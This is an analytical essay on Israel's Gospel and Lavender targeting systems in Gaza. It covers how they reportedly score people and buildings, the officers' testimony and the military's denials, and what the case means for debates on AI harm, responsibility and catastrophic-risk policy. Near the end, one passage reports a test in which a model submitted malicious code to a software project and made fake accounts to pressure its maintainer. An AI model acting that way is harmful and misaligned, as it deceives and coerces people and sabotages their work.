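# The Gospel and Lavender in debates on AI ethics and AI safety

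## What was reported about the two systems, and what the Israeli military disputes

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender are data-analysis systems that Israeli military intelligence uses. Intelligence officers have told journalists that during the war that began in October 2023, the army relied on The Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets in Gaza, and on Lavender to propose people. The military confirms that both tools exist and rejects most of what the officers say about them. The war followed an attack by Hamas militants that killed around 1,200 people in Israel. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Gaza's health authorities put the number of Palestinians killed at more than 73,000.

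The public learned of the two systems mainly through investigations that the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call ran in November 2023 and April 2024. Some writers on AI have since cited the case as proof that AI already does grave harm, others as a reason to worry less about future AI catastrophes, and still others as a warning that human approval can be a weak safeguard. They all rely on the same few facts, most of which rest on anonymous testimony that the military disputes.

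### What each system takes in and puts out

In its September technical and legal assessment of the Israeli tools, Human Rights Watch (2024) describes The Gospel as an algorithm that processes surveillance data and generates lists of structures to attack. According to press reports, the lists include military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts told journalists that power targets are civilian structures the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

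Lavender gives each person a score for how strongly the data associate them with an armed group. A separate tool, Where's Daddy?, tracks the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an operator when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. The army could therefore draw on Lavender to choose a target and on Where's Daddy? to time a strike on that person's house.

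### How Lavender is thought to score people

Nobody outside the military has published an inspection of Lavender, so every account of its inner workings is a reconstruction. Legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak give one of the more detailed accounts in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026). In their account, the process begins with data that Israel's control over Gaza makes available: phone locations, communications, video surveillance, payments, drone footage and family relations. The system also receives examples of a few people whom the military has confirmed as militants. The software looks for what these people have in common and gives everyone else in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely they resemble them. People then set a threshold, and everyone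 who scores above it becomes a potential target.

Computer scientists call this positive-unlabeled learning. An ordinary spam filter learns from messages that users have marked as spam and messages they have marked as genuine. Here, only the known militants are labeled. Everyone else is unlabeled, including both civilians and militants whom nobody has identified yet.

A score of 80 measures how closely a person resembles the known cases and does not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance that the person is a militant. The training data also include nobody whom an analyst has confirmed as a civilian, so they do not show on their own how often the system marks civilians. Measuring that requires checking a sample of the results by other means. The method also depends heavily on the known cases being typical. If the army mostly knows commanders, the software learns to find people who resemble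 commanders.

The evidence that Lavender works this way is indirect, but there is a fair amount of it. Human Rights Watch found a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a positive-unlabeled tool "for finding new terrorists". He said that the military first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool is either Lavender or a closely related tool built on the same technology. The organization also cites a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, about a very similar "target machine". Sariel listed signs that could raise suspicion, including membership of a chat group with a suspected militant and frequent changes of phone or address, though many people in a war zone change phones and addresses.

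The threshold matters a good deal. Take an invented town of 10,000 adults, 200 of them militants, and suppose that the scores fall like this:

| Threshold | People on the list | Militants among them | Others | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 80 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| 70 | 400 | 180 | 220 | 55% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 doubles the number of militants on the list, but it also makes the list four times as long and raises the number of people on it by mistake from 10 to 220. Mistakes rise this much because most of the militants who closely resemble the known cases were already on the list, while some of the town's thousands of other residents resemble those cases a little. All three rows use the same software and differ only in the cut-off, which people choose. For Lavender, Israeli officers choose it, according to the reports that Human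 Rights Watch reviewed.

### The testimony of the six officers

The figures that writers on AI quote most often come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 and Local Call published on 3 April 2024 and shared with the Guardian. Yuval Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. They told him that in the first weeks of the war the army relied on Lavender almost completely and treated its output "as if it were a human decision".

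In that period, they said, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. This figure counts people marked, not strikes or deaths. The army could mark a man and never attack him, and an attack on one marked man could kill many people who had not been marked. The number also depended on the threshold for marking someone, and a different threshold could have produced a much longer or shorter list.

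The officers also said that the army knew the system made what it regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases. An error rate depends on the threshold at which it is measured, as the invented town shows, and just as much on who counts as a militant, so the 10 percent figure does not establish that 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Suppose that 30 of the 90 "militants" in the table's first row are clerks with some loose tie to an armed group. The error rate is 10 percent if the analysts count them as militants and 40 percent if they count only fighters, with the same names on the list. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or with none. The 10 percent covers only wrongly marked people, so it excludes relatives and neighbours who die when a bomb hits the right man's house.

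The third figure, 20 seconds, comes from one officer. He said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he would normally spend about that long on each target before authorising a bombing, enough to make sure that the person was male. He was describing his own work in the early stage of the war, so the figure is not a measured average or an estimate of the total time from a name to a strike. The other officers described a general approval to adopt Lavender's lists without any duty to examine the underlying intelligence, which makes it less likely that he was simply careless.

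Abraham also reported that the army had a permissive policy on how many civilians it was prepared to kill along with a target. The starkest version of this claim comes from a speaker in *Naza*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor in 2026, and it reached the press partly through the military's denial. According to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the military summarised the speaker's claim as an automatic authorisation to put 20 civilians at risk in a strike on a junior operative and 200 in a strike on a senior commander. It denied that its binding directives had ever granted such an authorisation. In separate reporting by the Washington Post, republished by the NZ Herald, people familiar with the military's practices, including soldiers, said that it had significantly raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept.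 This supports the account of a permissive policy, but not the specific numbers. Such a limit would not establish how many civilians died in a typical strike. Commanders would also have set it, which matters for the dispute over whether AI or policy caused the deaths.

### The military's reply

In a written response to the Guardian's questions about Lavender, the Israeli military (IDF) said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or one that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said that what the journalists called a system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It added that IDF directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

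The IDF also said in the statement that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and expected harm to civilians for each target. It said commanders base this assessment on what they know before the strike, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

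The IDF published a longer account in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The account describes The Gospel as a tool that combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects that an analyst might investigate for links to an armed group (IDF, 2024). According to the IDF, the analyst must examine the suggestions thoroughly, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that neither The Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target, and that both tools make its analysts better informed and less prone to error.

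The reporting and the Israeli military disagree less about The Gospel than their tone suggests, since both describe software that proposes structures to a human analyst. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) compares the accounts and notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts of Lavender conflict directly, because the military describes a database that cross-references sources, while the reporting describes a model that scores a population. The Unit 8200 presentation is hard to reconcile with the military's claim that it uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist.

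Much of the reply, however, concerns what the rules require, while the officers were describing what people did in the first weeks of the war. Strict rules and 20-second reviews can exist in the same army. The accounts part ways again over the orders themselves: the officers say that they had no duty to check the intelligence behind a name, and the military says that its directives impose exactly that duty. Outsiders cannot settle this. As RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* puts the difficulty, nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. (RUSI is a British defence research institute.)

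### What Human Rights Watch and "Naza" added

Human Rights Watch did not have that access either. It worked from official statements, press reports, interviews, and material that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. It confirmed that the military uses a tool with the function of Where's Daddy?, but could not confirm any other technical details of it. The material posted online concerned a different system, which tracked phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. Human Rights Watch had less information about The Gospel than about Lavender, and said only that The Gospel likely uses positive-unlabeled learning. It could not document when and where the army used any of these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Its conclusion that they rely on faulty data and may be increasing the danger to civilians is therefore a judgement about this kind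 of tool and is not based on evidence from any particular strike.

The film *Naza*, whose title is the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. The directors write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Balmer reports that the officers described an AI-assisted system that used data from thousands of hacked phones to find targets. They said the words "daddy's home", picked up from a child's phone, would be enough to trigger an airstrike. Abraham told Reuters that the expected number of civilian deaths was sometimes 500.

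That is four times as many witnesses as in April 2024, but they do not independently confirm the earlier story, since the directors say they had already published some of the testimony in their investigative reports. The Washington Post's reporting is stronger corroboration because it had more than a dozen sources and documents of its own.

The IDF responded a day after the premiere, saying that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served, and that only human personnel select and approve strikes. Ben Kimon reports that on 1 October the IDF added that AI has "never independently selected targets", that Lavender is a database that assists analysts, and that the IDF never planned or approved a strike in which it expected anything close to 500 civilian deaths. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports the military's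 complaints that the film offers no dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, and that the witnesses saw only the early, intelligence stage of a much longer process. The military had not received a copy of the film and relied partly on a representative who attended a screening.

The complaint about missing details is fair, because outsiders can't match a claim to a strike without a date and a place. The point about early stages is weaker. It weakens what the witnesses say about final approvals, but Lavender is used at the intelligence stage. The witnesses also have reasons to be vague. In October, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu accused them of harming Israel's diplomatic and security interests, according to The A.V. Club's *NAZA interviewees now facing prosecution from Israeli government* (2026).

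### Why these are not autonomous weapons

The Gospel and Lavender process data and give information to military planners, and a person decides separately whether to attack. Software of this kind is usually called a decision support system. Popular accounts sometimes speak of killer robots, but an autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty against such weapons, says the Israeli tools are not among them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper that asks for more exact terms, treats Lavender as one of the most notable examples of systems used to nominate targets, and puts The Gospel in the same class.

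The label is correct on both sides' accounts, since even an officer who took only 20 seconds approved each bombing before it happened. But Fortune (2024) observed when the Lavender story broke that years of warnings about AI in war had led mostly to coverage of machines that fire on their own. A rule against such machines would not apply to a system that gives an officer a list. Human Rights Watch still thinks the dangers are similar, because users cannot check how the software arrived at a name, and its apparent precision makes them more likely to trust it.

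## Did AI cause the harm, or did the people who used it?

Writers on AI ethics often cite Lavender and The Gospel as examples of harm that AI has already done, but they mean different things by this. Some mean that the software picked the wrong people. Others mean that it let the army kill on a scale that human analysts could not have supported, or that it let officers and politicians avoid responsibility for what they did. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A list with no mistakes could still make mass killing easier, and an army could blame its decisions on a tool that it hardly used.

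### Errors

There is fair evidence that the software made mistakes. Besides the officers' figure of 10 percent, the Washington Post article in the NZ Herald describes an internal audit that found some of the army's systems for processing Arabic were inaccurate and failed to recognise key slang words. Changing phone numbers often is one of the reported warning signs, but two French researchers point out that journalists and human rights activists also do this (cited in *Algorithmic targeting*, Muzen Ismailovic's 2025 paper for the Belgian research institute GRIP).

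Mistakes of this kind explain only some of the civilian deaths, though. Suppose that an army bombs 100 marked men at home, that each lives with four civilians, and that everyone in the house dies. If ten of the men were civilians listed by mistake, the strikes kill those ten and the 400 people living with the marked men, or 410 civilians in all. Without those mistakes, the army would make only 90 strikes, which would still kill 360 civilians. The numbers are invented, but the officers did describe strikes on family homes. According to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an early commentary on The Gospel, most civilian harm from the air strikes was "intentional and accounted for", because the army had precise munitions and knew a great deal about who was near each target.

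This is why Zhanpei Fang, in *Ghost in a rhetorical machine*, an essay for the newsletter Reboot, warns critics against arguing over accuracy at all. Fang argues that anyone who asks whether Lavender is accurate enough has accepted the military's framing and lost sight of the decision to bomb people in their homes. Fang adds that even an error rate of 0.005 percent would not matter. That goes too far, since in the example above, ten men and the forty people who lived with them died because of errors. But Fang is right that a better model would not prevent most of the deaths.

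People also decide whether a model's errors get corrected. Noah Sylvia points out in his article for RUSI that a model repeats its mistakes unless analysts feed the results of strikes back into it, and he found no sign that the army was doing so. According to Abraham's reporting, the army had stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants.

### Scale

Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, gives the fullest version of the argument about scale. He begins with an exchange later published by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000. Halevi said the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. By 10 November,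 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, concludes that the leaders already had the intent and that "what AI supplied was the means".

The totals are easier to judge as daily rates. Ben Daniel notes that 15,000 is more than twice the total for the 2014 war. Ismailovic gives a figure for the 2021 war, when the army was already using The Gospel.

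| War | Targets attacked | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | fewer than 7,500 | 51 | fewer than 150 |
| 2021 | more than 1,500 | 11 | about 140 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | about 430 |

In 2021 the army had The Gospel but attacked targets at about the same rate as in 2014. The rate tripled only in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the wars had different aims and the officers describe mass reliance on Lavender only in the 2023 war. Still, it suggests that having the software was not enough to produce bombing on this scale.

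The bombing was fastest at the start of the war, when the army could still draw on targets it had stored beforehand. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, collected the air force's early announcements for his Opinio Juris article. They put the number of targets at 3,600 in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. From then until day 35, the average was about 15 an hour. If AI made a difference to the total, it was probably by keeping the campaign supplied with targets once that stock ran low. This fits Ben Daniel's argument that the army's existing procedures could not *sustain* what the government wanted.

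The Gospel alone would not have filled the gap. Ismailovic puts its output at up to 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year from human analysts. Even at 100 a day, it would have produced 3,500 targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of the total. The rest must have come from Lavender, the old stock, human analysts, or a faster version of The Gospel than the one Ismailovic describes.

None of this establishes what the army would have done without AI. "With or without AI, the destruction would perhaps have been the same," Ismailovic writes, adding that nobody can observe the alternative. Ben Daniel's own anecdote gives this doubt some support, because a prime minister who does not care about targets might have got the bombing he wanted without a list of them. Ben Daniel answers that the lists also gave the bombing a legal form. Officers could approve each strike separately, and without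 the software, he argues, the killing could not have received legal approval inside the army. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether Israeli officers would have bombed on the same scale without approved targets. Halevi's reply suggests that approval mattered to him, but it is one remark, reported second-hand.

Amy Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion piece for Israel National News, accepts much of Ben Daniel's causal account but reaches the opposite judgment. She agrees that human analysts could not have produced tens of thousands of targets within weeks. But she argues that Israel had to move fast because Hamas was holding more than 240 hostages, allies were pressing for a quick end to the war, and a country that relies on reservists could not fight for years on several fronts. She contends that without Lavender, Israel would have had to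 give up on individual targets and flatten whole areas. She adds that human judgment is not a neutral standard for comparison, since people who pick out suspects bring their own prejudices.

Her last point is a good one, and nobody has published a comparison of Lavender's errors with those of human analysts working under the same pressure. The claim about flattening is harder to accept. It compares Lavender with something worse and leaves out the option of not attacking most low-ranking suspects at home. Ben Daniel also cites a UN satellite analysis that found about 78 percent of all structures in Gaza damaged or destroyed by July 2025. Much of that damage came long after the first weeks, and the figure does not separate air strikes from other causes, but it is hard to argue in light of it that targeting software spared Gaza from being flattened.

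Policy and software probably caused the harm together. Abraham's first investigation, published in November 2023 and later reposted as *Israel's Calculated Bombing of Gaza Reveals Mass Murder Intent*, listed AI as one of three likely factors, along with wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on civilian deaths. A limit of 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant permits far more deaths when software supplies tens of thousands of names than when analysts can identify only a few hundred. The scale argument is therefore most convincing for strikes on low-ranking suspects in their homes, and much weaker for the destruction of Gaza as a whole.

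### Responsibility

In *Lavender, "The Gospel", and the Scale of AI War*, written two weeks after the Lavender report, the sociologist Alex Hanna (2024) argues that the software gave the army "plausible deniability" by letting it point to a tool as its grounds for killing whole families. She quotes an officer from Abraham's report who had lost people on 7 October: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." "The technology is not the issue," she writes; it could have been a basic statistical model or a simple map of who knows whom.

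Sophia Goodfriend interviewed experts on law and technology for *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, published in +972 Magazine the same month. The experts objected to news coverage that depicted weapons slipping out of human control. In Goodfriend's account, officials lowered the criteria for killing someone at home, raised the number of civilians who could die in each strike, and used the tools within an ordinary chain of command. The technology reporter Brian Merchant told her that AI gives militaries "a rationale to be more violent".

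Fang puts the case most sharply, arguing that officers and politicians are "faking a hand-off of responsibility" because people had already made the choices when they decided which data to collect and whom to label a militant. Fang even calls it irrelevant whether the army really uses the systems. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about scale, which depends on the army using them to keep a bombing campaign supplied with targets. Hanna avoids the problem by treating Lavender as both an excuse and a means of killing more people.

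In its public replies about Lavender, the Israeli military has insisted that people select and approve every target. This is another difficulty for the view that the software is mainly an alibi, since one would then expect the military to blame it. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić 2026) argues that AI lets states do just that, by presenting civilian deaths as the result of algorithmic "errors". Any deniability in the Israeli case must come less directly, from how the army divides up the decision.

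### What an officer delegates by adopting a score

Before an army bombs a man's house, someone must decide what counts as a militant, how strong the evidence must be, whether this man meets that standard, how many civilian deaths to accept, and whether to go ahead. An officer who adopts Lavender's score delegates the decision about whether the man meets the standard. The officer still has the authority to approve or refuse the strike, but the only reason he can give for targeting the man is the high score.

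The people who set the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths make the decision themselves, in advance, for every case. Sylvia cites reported limits of 15 to 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. In a lecture reported by a German privacy association (Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, *Bericht*, 2026), Rehak said that on some days the system at first found no enemies, and operators lowered the threshold so that the planned strikes could go on. The operators thereby added people to the list without having looked at any of them.

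The person who sets such parameters has more influence over how many people die than any officer on shift, although setting them from an office may well feel like "the ultimate abdication of responsibility", as a former intelligence soldier described it to the London Review of Books in *Kill Lists*. Rehak likewise places responsibility with politicians, commanders and the companies that supplied the technology.

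However, the arrangement leaves a gap, because nobody weighs whether the evidence justifies killing the man. Those who choose the threshold never see the names, and an officer who approves a name in seconds has not examined the evidence. Each can truthfully say that someone else made the other half of the decision, even if both acted in good faith. Senior commanders would have had difficulty noticing this, because the reports they received did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an AI system, according to a former senior official in the NZ Herald article. This account depends on the disputed testimony. The military says its rules require analysts to examine every target independently, and if they did, there was no gap.

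### Whether the army could have used the tools lawfully

Elliott thinks that such tools are "not necessarily" immoral. He argues that Lavender and The Gospel could have served as a kind of specialised search engine if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people and each building. In his reconstruction, the army built them to assist analysts and then, in the fury after 7 October, used them to validate targets. His condition is demanding but not absurd. If each person took two hours to investigate, an arbitrary figure, about 180 analysts working twelve-hour shifts could get through all 37,000 in 35 days.

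Sylvia reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks AI could make targeting more accurate if the army set a high threshold, checked each result against other intelligence and made sure analysts understood how the model had arrived at it. In his view, the army instead used AI to speed up and expand its targeting, and he blames any failure to spare civilians "solely on human choices".

A former military lawyer named Cox defended the army in the comments under Elliott's article. He warned against trusting anonymous sources and denied that a lawyer must review every target file. He argued that one could reasonably conclude from the same facts that the army cares about the law and used technology to comply with it. His caution about the sources is fair, but his reading requires careful review after the software has produced a name, and the officers said this review was missing.

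### Woodcock and Rehak's argument about design

In the interview about their June 2026 paper, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, and in Rehak's lecture, Woodcock and Rehak argue that the harm follows from how the army built and configured the system, not from careless use of a sound tool. They argue that a model that looks for people who resemble militants will also pick up administrators and others with similar contacts and movements, so errors are part of its normal operation. The configuration also includes an accepted number of civilian deaths for each class of target. The army chose cheaper and less precise bombs for junior targets, and used Where's Daddy? to time strikes for when the man was likely to be at home. On this account, when a family dies, the system has worked as its users set it up. The German version of the interview, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026),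 reports that both researchers want such systems shut down immediately.

How far this answers Elliott and Sylvia depends on what "the system" includes. If it means the whole arrangement of model, threshold, casualty limits, bombs and timing, the testimony supports the conclusion well, but most of those parts are human choices, as Sylvia also says. If it means the scoring model alone, the argument is weaker, because an army could use the same model with a very high threshold, allow no civilian deaths and never strike a home.

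Woodcock and Rehak's argument from the tool's purpose is stronger. Sariel, the former head of Unit 8200, wrote that he wanted a machine to overcome the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Elliott's large team of analysts would restore that bottleneck. Ismailovic observes that fully checking such a system would slow it so much that it would lose much of its military value. An army could still use the software carefully, but it has little reason to if it adopted the software for speed.

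Rehak makes a stronger claim in the summary of a June talk, *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (2026), where he calls civilian harm the "actual goal" of such systems. The casualty limits indicate that officers expected and accepted civilian deaths, which is a grave charge, but they do not establish that harming civilians was the goal.

### How far the case carries over to other AI

Even if one of these arguments succeeds against Lavender, it may not apply to AI in general. *Stop Saying "AI"*, by Nathan Wood and his co-authors, makes this objection by going through military systems type by type and finding different faults in each. Face recognition may produce false matches or be biased by people's appearance. A program that listens to intercepted calls may flag a harmless local expression because its makers did not train it on the dialect. Software that nominates targets lets people offload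 the decision about who might live or die. Autonomous weapons may be less prone to that fault, but their reliability is more of a concern. AI that predicts when an aircraft needs maintenance has little in common with any of these.

The objection is strongest against the claim about errors. Lavender's mistakes come from learning what militants look like from a few known cases, and they are almost no evidence of how reliable a chatbot or a medical scanner is. The claim about scale applies more widely, to any system that speeds up a slow step in a harmful process, whether or not it learns from data. Hanna's argument doesn't depend on AI, since she thinks a simple network map would have served the army just as well. That protects her argument from the objection, but it also makes Lavender a weaker example of a harm specific to AI.

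## Does the case count against a focus on catastrophic risk?

Some people who work on AI worry most about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Within weeks of the Lavender report, other writers were citing the case against them. The argument usually appears in pieces, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The public, researchers and governments have limited attention for the dangers of AI.
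2. Extinction and machine takeover get a large share of it.
3. AI is already helping an army to kill people.
4. So attention should move from extinction and takeover to AI in war.

The conclusion also assumes that attention would do more good if it moved away from catastrophic risk. That depends on how likely the catastrophes are, what anyone can do about them, and whether a lack of attention is what stops governments from restraining military AI. The fact that past harms are certain and future ones are not doesn't settle where an extra researcher or law would help most.

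### The main versions

Mark O'Connell made the bluntest case in a column for The Irish Times in April 2024. He describes a quarrel in Silicon Valley between "doomers", who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, and "accelerationists", who want to build it faster. He finds both sides implausible and calls the extinction scenario "palpably absurd". He thinks it strange that their quarrel gets so much attention while an army uses AI to choose whom to kill, and says the doomers "have nothing to say" about that. If the extinction scenario is absurd, its absurdity supplies the missing premise, since attention to an impossible danger is wasted. But O'Connell asserts the absurdity without arguing for it, so his column gives people who think the danger is real no reason to change their focus.

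In *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, the digital rights organisation Access Now makes a more modest complaint. It argues that talk of AI escaping human control has led people to picture AI warfare as "killer robots" on the loose, when "much more mundane" surveillance systems are doing the damage. It treats Lavender as the extreme form of predictive policing, in which police use software to guess who will commit a crime, and it wants governments to ban both. This argument works even if extinction is a serious possibility, because it requires only that the wrong picture of AI leads to laws that miss systems like Lavender. Jacobin's *Israel's War Crimes in Gaza Show the Real Danger of AI*, also from 2024, calls man-made atrocity the "most pressing menace" from AI, ahead of machine takeover. Someone could accept that claim about urgency and still want a good deal of work on takeover.

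Louis Mahon, an AI researcher, made the same criticism of AI ethics in an August 2025 Current Affairs article, *“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*. He writes that discussions in the field cover deceptive AI, biased chatbots and driverless cars but make "essentially no mention" of war. Their example of a "bad actor", he says, is an individual building a bioweapon with a chatbot, and they leave out the US Department of Defense. He blames this omission on military research funding and a Silicon Valley view that American power is benign.

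Mahon's charge is unfair to a good part of the field. Five months before the Lavender report, VentureBeat's *AI community fractured over Israel-Hamas war* (2023) described a bitter dispute among AI ethicists over an open letter on the war. One critic of the letter objected that ruling out AI in wartime would "jeopardize the safety of many", and pointed to Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Alex Hanna's essay on Lavender followed in April 2024. The charge fits company ethics teams and large conferences better, and Mahon opens with those examples. He also wrote that large language models had little military value. By April 2026 there were reports that the US had used one of them, Anthropic's Claude, in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

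### "Mind the Gap" and the rules for large models

The most careful version of the argument is about law. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) contends that governments have built AI policy around the wrong military danger. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, and Meredith Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal.

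They criticize policy on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Much of that policy rests on the fear that these models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One result was the compute threshold, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set that number at 10^26 operations for reporting, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Other proposals would restrict the release of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

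Khlaaf and her co-authors object that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Almost no model passed the threshold when they wrote, and developers had matched the abilities of large models with far less compute. Withholding the weights does not secure a model either, because attackers can recover some of its training data and parameters by querying it. Above all, they argue that neither rule covers surveillance and targeting, the military uses with the clearest record of deployment. Lavender, The Gospel and Where's Daddy? are their main examples.

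They would start instead from the personal data that companies scrape from the web or buy from brokers to train commercial models. The same data can help an army or a hostile state find and track people, so they want policymakers to treat it as a proliferation risk, much like data about biological weapons. They suggest removing personal data from the training data of foundation models, keeping military systems separate from commercial ones, and requiring records of where every part of a military AI system came from.

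They also concede that Lavender and The Gospel "are not foundation models themselves", and describe the systems as a precedent for what armies may do with such models. The concession takes up half a sentence, but a good deal follows from it:

| Rule | Would it have applied to Lavender? |
|---|---|
| Reporting of models above 10^26 operations | Almost certainly not, since a model that scores about two million people needs far less |
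| Limits on releasing the weights of large models | No, since the army had its own system and did not publish it |
| No personal data in commercial foundation models | No, since the army collected the data through its own surveillance |
| Records of how each military AI system was built | Yes, if Israel had adopted the rule |

The case does not show that compute thresholds failed, because nobody designed them to catch a system like this. It does show that the amount of computing behind a system is a poor guide to how many people it can help to kill, which is a good reason not to base AI policy on thresholds alone. But the case counts equally against the paper's leading proposal, because governments could have removed every name and address from every commercial model without affecting Lavender.

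A later paper by Khlaaf and West, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), partly closes this gap. It cites reports that the Israeli military used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. The output may then have fed into the targeting systems, where errors would accumulate. To use invented numbers, if a translation is right 90 percent of the time, and a score based on a correct translation is also right 90 percent of the time, both are right only 81 percent of the time. Rules for foundation models could cover the transcription and translation, though not the scoring itself.

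### The charge that AI safety made things worse

*Safety Co-Option* also makes the harsher accusation that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have lowered the standard for military systems. Khlaaf and West explain that in older fields such as nuclear power, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a particular system in a particular use. Engineers must then produce evidence that the system stays within that limit. AI developers instead test general capabilities and invoke an arms race with China and speculative "existential" risks. As a result, Khlaaf and West argue, armies adopt systems that nobody has properly tested for the job.

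The paper reproduces a scale that engineers use for how often a safety function may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure in 1 to 10 percent of cases, and the highest in no more than 0.01 percent. Lavender's reported error rate of about 10 percent would barely meet the lowest level. The comparison is loose, because the scale was not made for classifying people and the 10 percent depends on whom the army counted as a militant. Khlaaf and West give a clearer example, a method the army reportedly used to predict civilian casualties. It counted the people in an area from mobile phone data, so it missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was switched off, a flaw that an ordinary safety review would have caught.

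The case is therefore good evidence for Khlaaf and West's view of testing, but poor evidence that fear of extinction caused the problem. The Israeli military began using The Gospel in 2021, well before extinction became a prominent theme in AI policy, and it reportedly adopted the tools to find targets faster. Khlaaf and West's argument about the arms race concerns American policy, and there it applies only to some safety advocates, since several safety organisations campaign for limits on military AI.

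Their description of the danger from weapons of mass destruction as "hypothetical" is also dated, though the evidence is mixed. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 2026) treats that model as having reached the company's risk threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. However, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) found that older models made no significant difference to 153 novices attempting a core set of laboratory tasks. As for models that misbehave, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted.

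### What safety organisations said about Lavender

The Center for AI Safety, O'Connell's own example of a doomer organisation, published a one-sentence statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #34*, written in the same month as O'Connell's column, has a section on Lavender that explains the system's scores, quotes an officer who checked only that a target was a man, reports the Israeli denial and calls military AI a "growing risk". O'Connell's charge is therefore not true as it stands, and neither is the similar claim in an undated AI Now Institute post that the AI safety conversation "remains silent" on military AI.

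The same issue also gives the critics some support. In it, the organisation welcomes a plan by four US senators that "focuses exclusively on extreme risks" and would require licences for certain models above 10^26 operations. It offers no proposal on military AI, saying only that attempts to find one "have not yielded breakthroughs". The organisation discussed Lavender, but the plan it welcomed would not have affected the system, which is the gap that Khlaaf and her co-authors describe.

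Campaigners against killer robots noticed Lavender even though killer robots dominated the public picture. The Future of Life Institute, another prominent voice on extinction risk, started a newsletter on autonomous weapons six days before the Lavender report appeared. The May 2024 issue quoted Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House, who had told a conference in Vienna that the world needed "more Iron Domes, not more Lavenders", and the quotation included a link to the report. The issue also pointed readers to a BBC programme about AI targeting in Gaza. By 2026 the newsletter was covering decision support systems alongside autonomous weapons (Munro and Hehir, 2026, *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said that Lavender was not an autonomous weapon but raised serious concerns about automation bias and the loss of human control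 over force.

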